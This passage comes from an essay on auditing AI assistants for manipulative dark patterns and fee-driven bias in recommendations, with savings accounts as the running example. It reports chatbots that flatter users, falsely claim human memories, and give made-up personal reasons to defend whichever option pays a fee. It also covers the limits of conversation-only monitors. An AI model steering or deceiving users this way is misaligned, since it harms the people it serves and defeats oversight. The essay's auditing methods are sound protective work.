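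Resistance improved without any clear improvement in detection. Across the experiment, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies. People who saw the dismissible warnings flagged hardly more replies than those with no protection, and afterwards they were no more likely to report that dark patterns had been present. They may have seen no need to flag replies the dog had already flagged, but that would not explain their later reports.

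People could also notice a trick and still follow the chatbot's suggestion. They flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories or sensations more often than any other pattern, at 14%, yet followed the accompanying suggestions 73.3% of the time. They flagged 4% of the flattering replies and followed 77% of the suggestions in them.

An operator therefore can't cite a lack of complaints as evidence that its assistant is fair. Training users to spot manipulation may not protect them much, even if they learn to spot it. A specific warning at the moment of choice looks more promising. For the savings assistant, this could be a line above the "send" button: "This answer is not based on a comparison of interest rates."

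A monitor like AI Watchdog is more independent because it has no connection to the chatbot's operator, but it reads only the conversation. It could check which features the assistant covered and count the steps needed to refuse, but it couldn't detect the $50.

### Bias without payment

If an assistant favours well-known banks because their names appeared often in its training text, the payment test will not detect this bias. The chatbots that favoured established clothing brands in Zac and Gal's experiment may have had a similar bias.

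An auditor can test whether an assistant favors famous banks by swapping the banks' names and keeping the figures the same. If the assistant recommends the famous bank whether its account pays 4.2% or 3.6%, the name is outweighing the rate. Some of that preference may be sensible, because a name can carry real information, such as better branches or a longer record of treating customers well. The auditor could add those facts for every bank and see how much of the preference remains.

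The remaining bias is a defect that the operator should correct or tell users about. It would be too harsh to call it illegitimate from the start, because nobody chose it or profits from it. It becomes harder to excuse if the operator discovers it and then sells the famous bank a sponsorship deal that depends on it.

### Personalisation that users want

Someone who has told an assistant "I hate forms" may be pleased when it remembers. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the current request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible.

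Suppose the remark about forms dates from March, when the user was renewing a passport. In December, the user asks for the account with the best rate, and the assistant overrides that request by putting C first because it is quick to open. If the user had asked only for "a good account", C might be a reasonable suggestion, but if the assistant didn't mention the memory, the user couldn't object that $60 is worth half an hour of paperwork. A short explanation, such as "I put C first because you dislike forms," would solve this while keeping the personalisation.

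An assistant can also give personal reasons that played no part in its ranking. In the experiment with three drug companies, the assistant connected people's lives to whichever ranking it had to defend. The payment test can expose this if the auditor keeps the user's profile fixed and changes which option pays the fee. If the assistant writes "you're busy, so C suits you" when C pays, and "you're busy, so B's easy withdrawals suit you" when B pays, it is using the profile to sell an option rather than to choose one.

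### Influence nobody intended

Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that dark patterns can come from training, prompting or personalisation without anyone designing them. The tests can still detect these patterns because they measure what the assistant does. Blame is a separate matter and should depend partly on what the operator does once a pattern is found.

Suppose the operator let software choose between thousands of opening questions, and it picked the one about a five-minute set-up because that question sold the most accounts. In March, a payment test gives a difference of 0.50. If the operator replaces the question that week, it has found and repaired a fault, but if it keeps the question until June because sales are good, it has chosen the influence, even though the software picked the question.

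This seems to reward operators that never test anything. The worry is realistic, since the trading-app companies the UK regulator asked had run no such tests of their own features. Ignorance should therefore excuse only effects that a reasonable operator would not have looked for. An operator that earns $50 from one account and nothing from the others has an obvious reason to check its ranking.

### Auditing without the logs

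Outsiders can run many of these tests from ordinary user accounts. They can survey people about a reply, compare its contents with what the market offers and count the messages it takes to refuse. They can also paste in a list of savings accounts and shuffle it, though this won't show how the assistant treats pages it finds itself. They can recruit savers for the hindsight test if they know enough about the ranking to explain it.

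The payment test is the hardest to run, because only the operator can switch the fee off. An outsider may still find a natural experiment. Suppose C's bank starts paying on 1 March, and C's first-place rate rises from 30% in February to 52% in March. Meanwhile, it rises from 25% to 29% in a rival assistant that receives no fee. Subtracting the rival's 4-point rise from the 22-point rise leaves 18 points that the fee may explain. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because the operator could have changed its model in the same week. The auditor also needs to know when the contract began.

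Test accounts have no real history, so tests that use them may miss steering that depends on what an assistant knows about someone. Users can donate their conversations, but donors may be unusual, and a conversation doesn't show which pages or adverts the assistant read before replying. If the operator won't supply records of what the assistant read, testers should report the influence of payment as "unproven", and the operator shouldn't be able to advertise that result as a pass.

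Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but not to refuse the payment test, because the test doesn't require anyone to read a real customer's messages. An auditor can write the 100 requests, watch the operator run them with and without the fee, and take away only the two counts (62 and 12 in the savings example).
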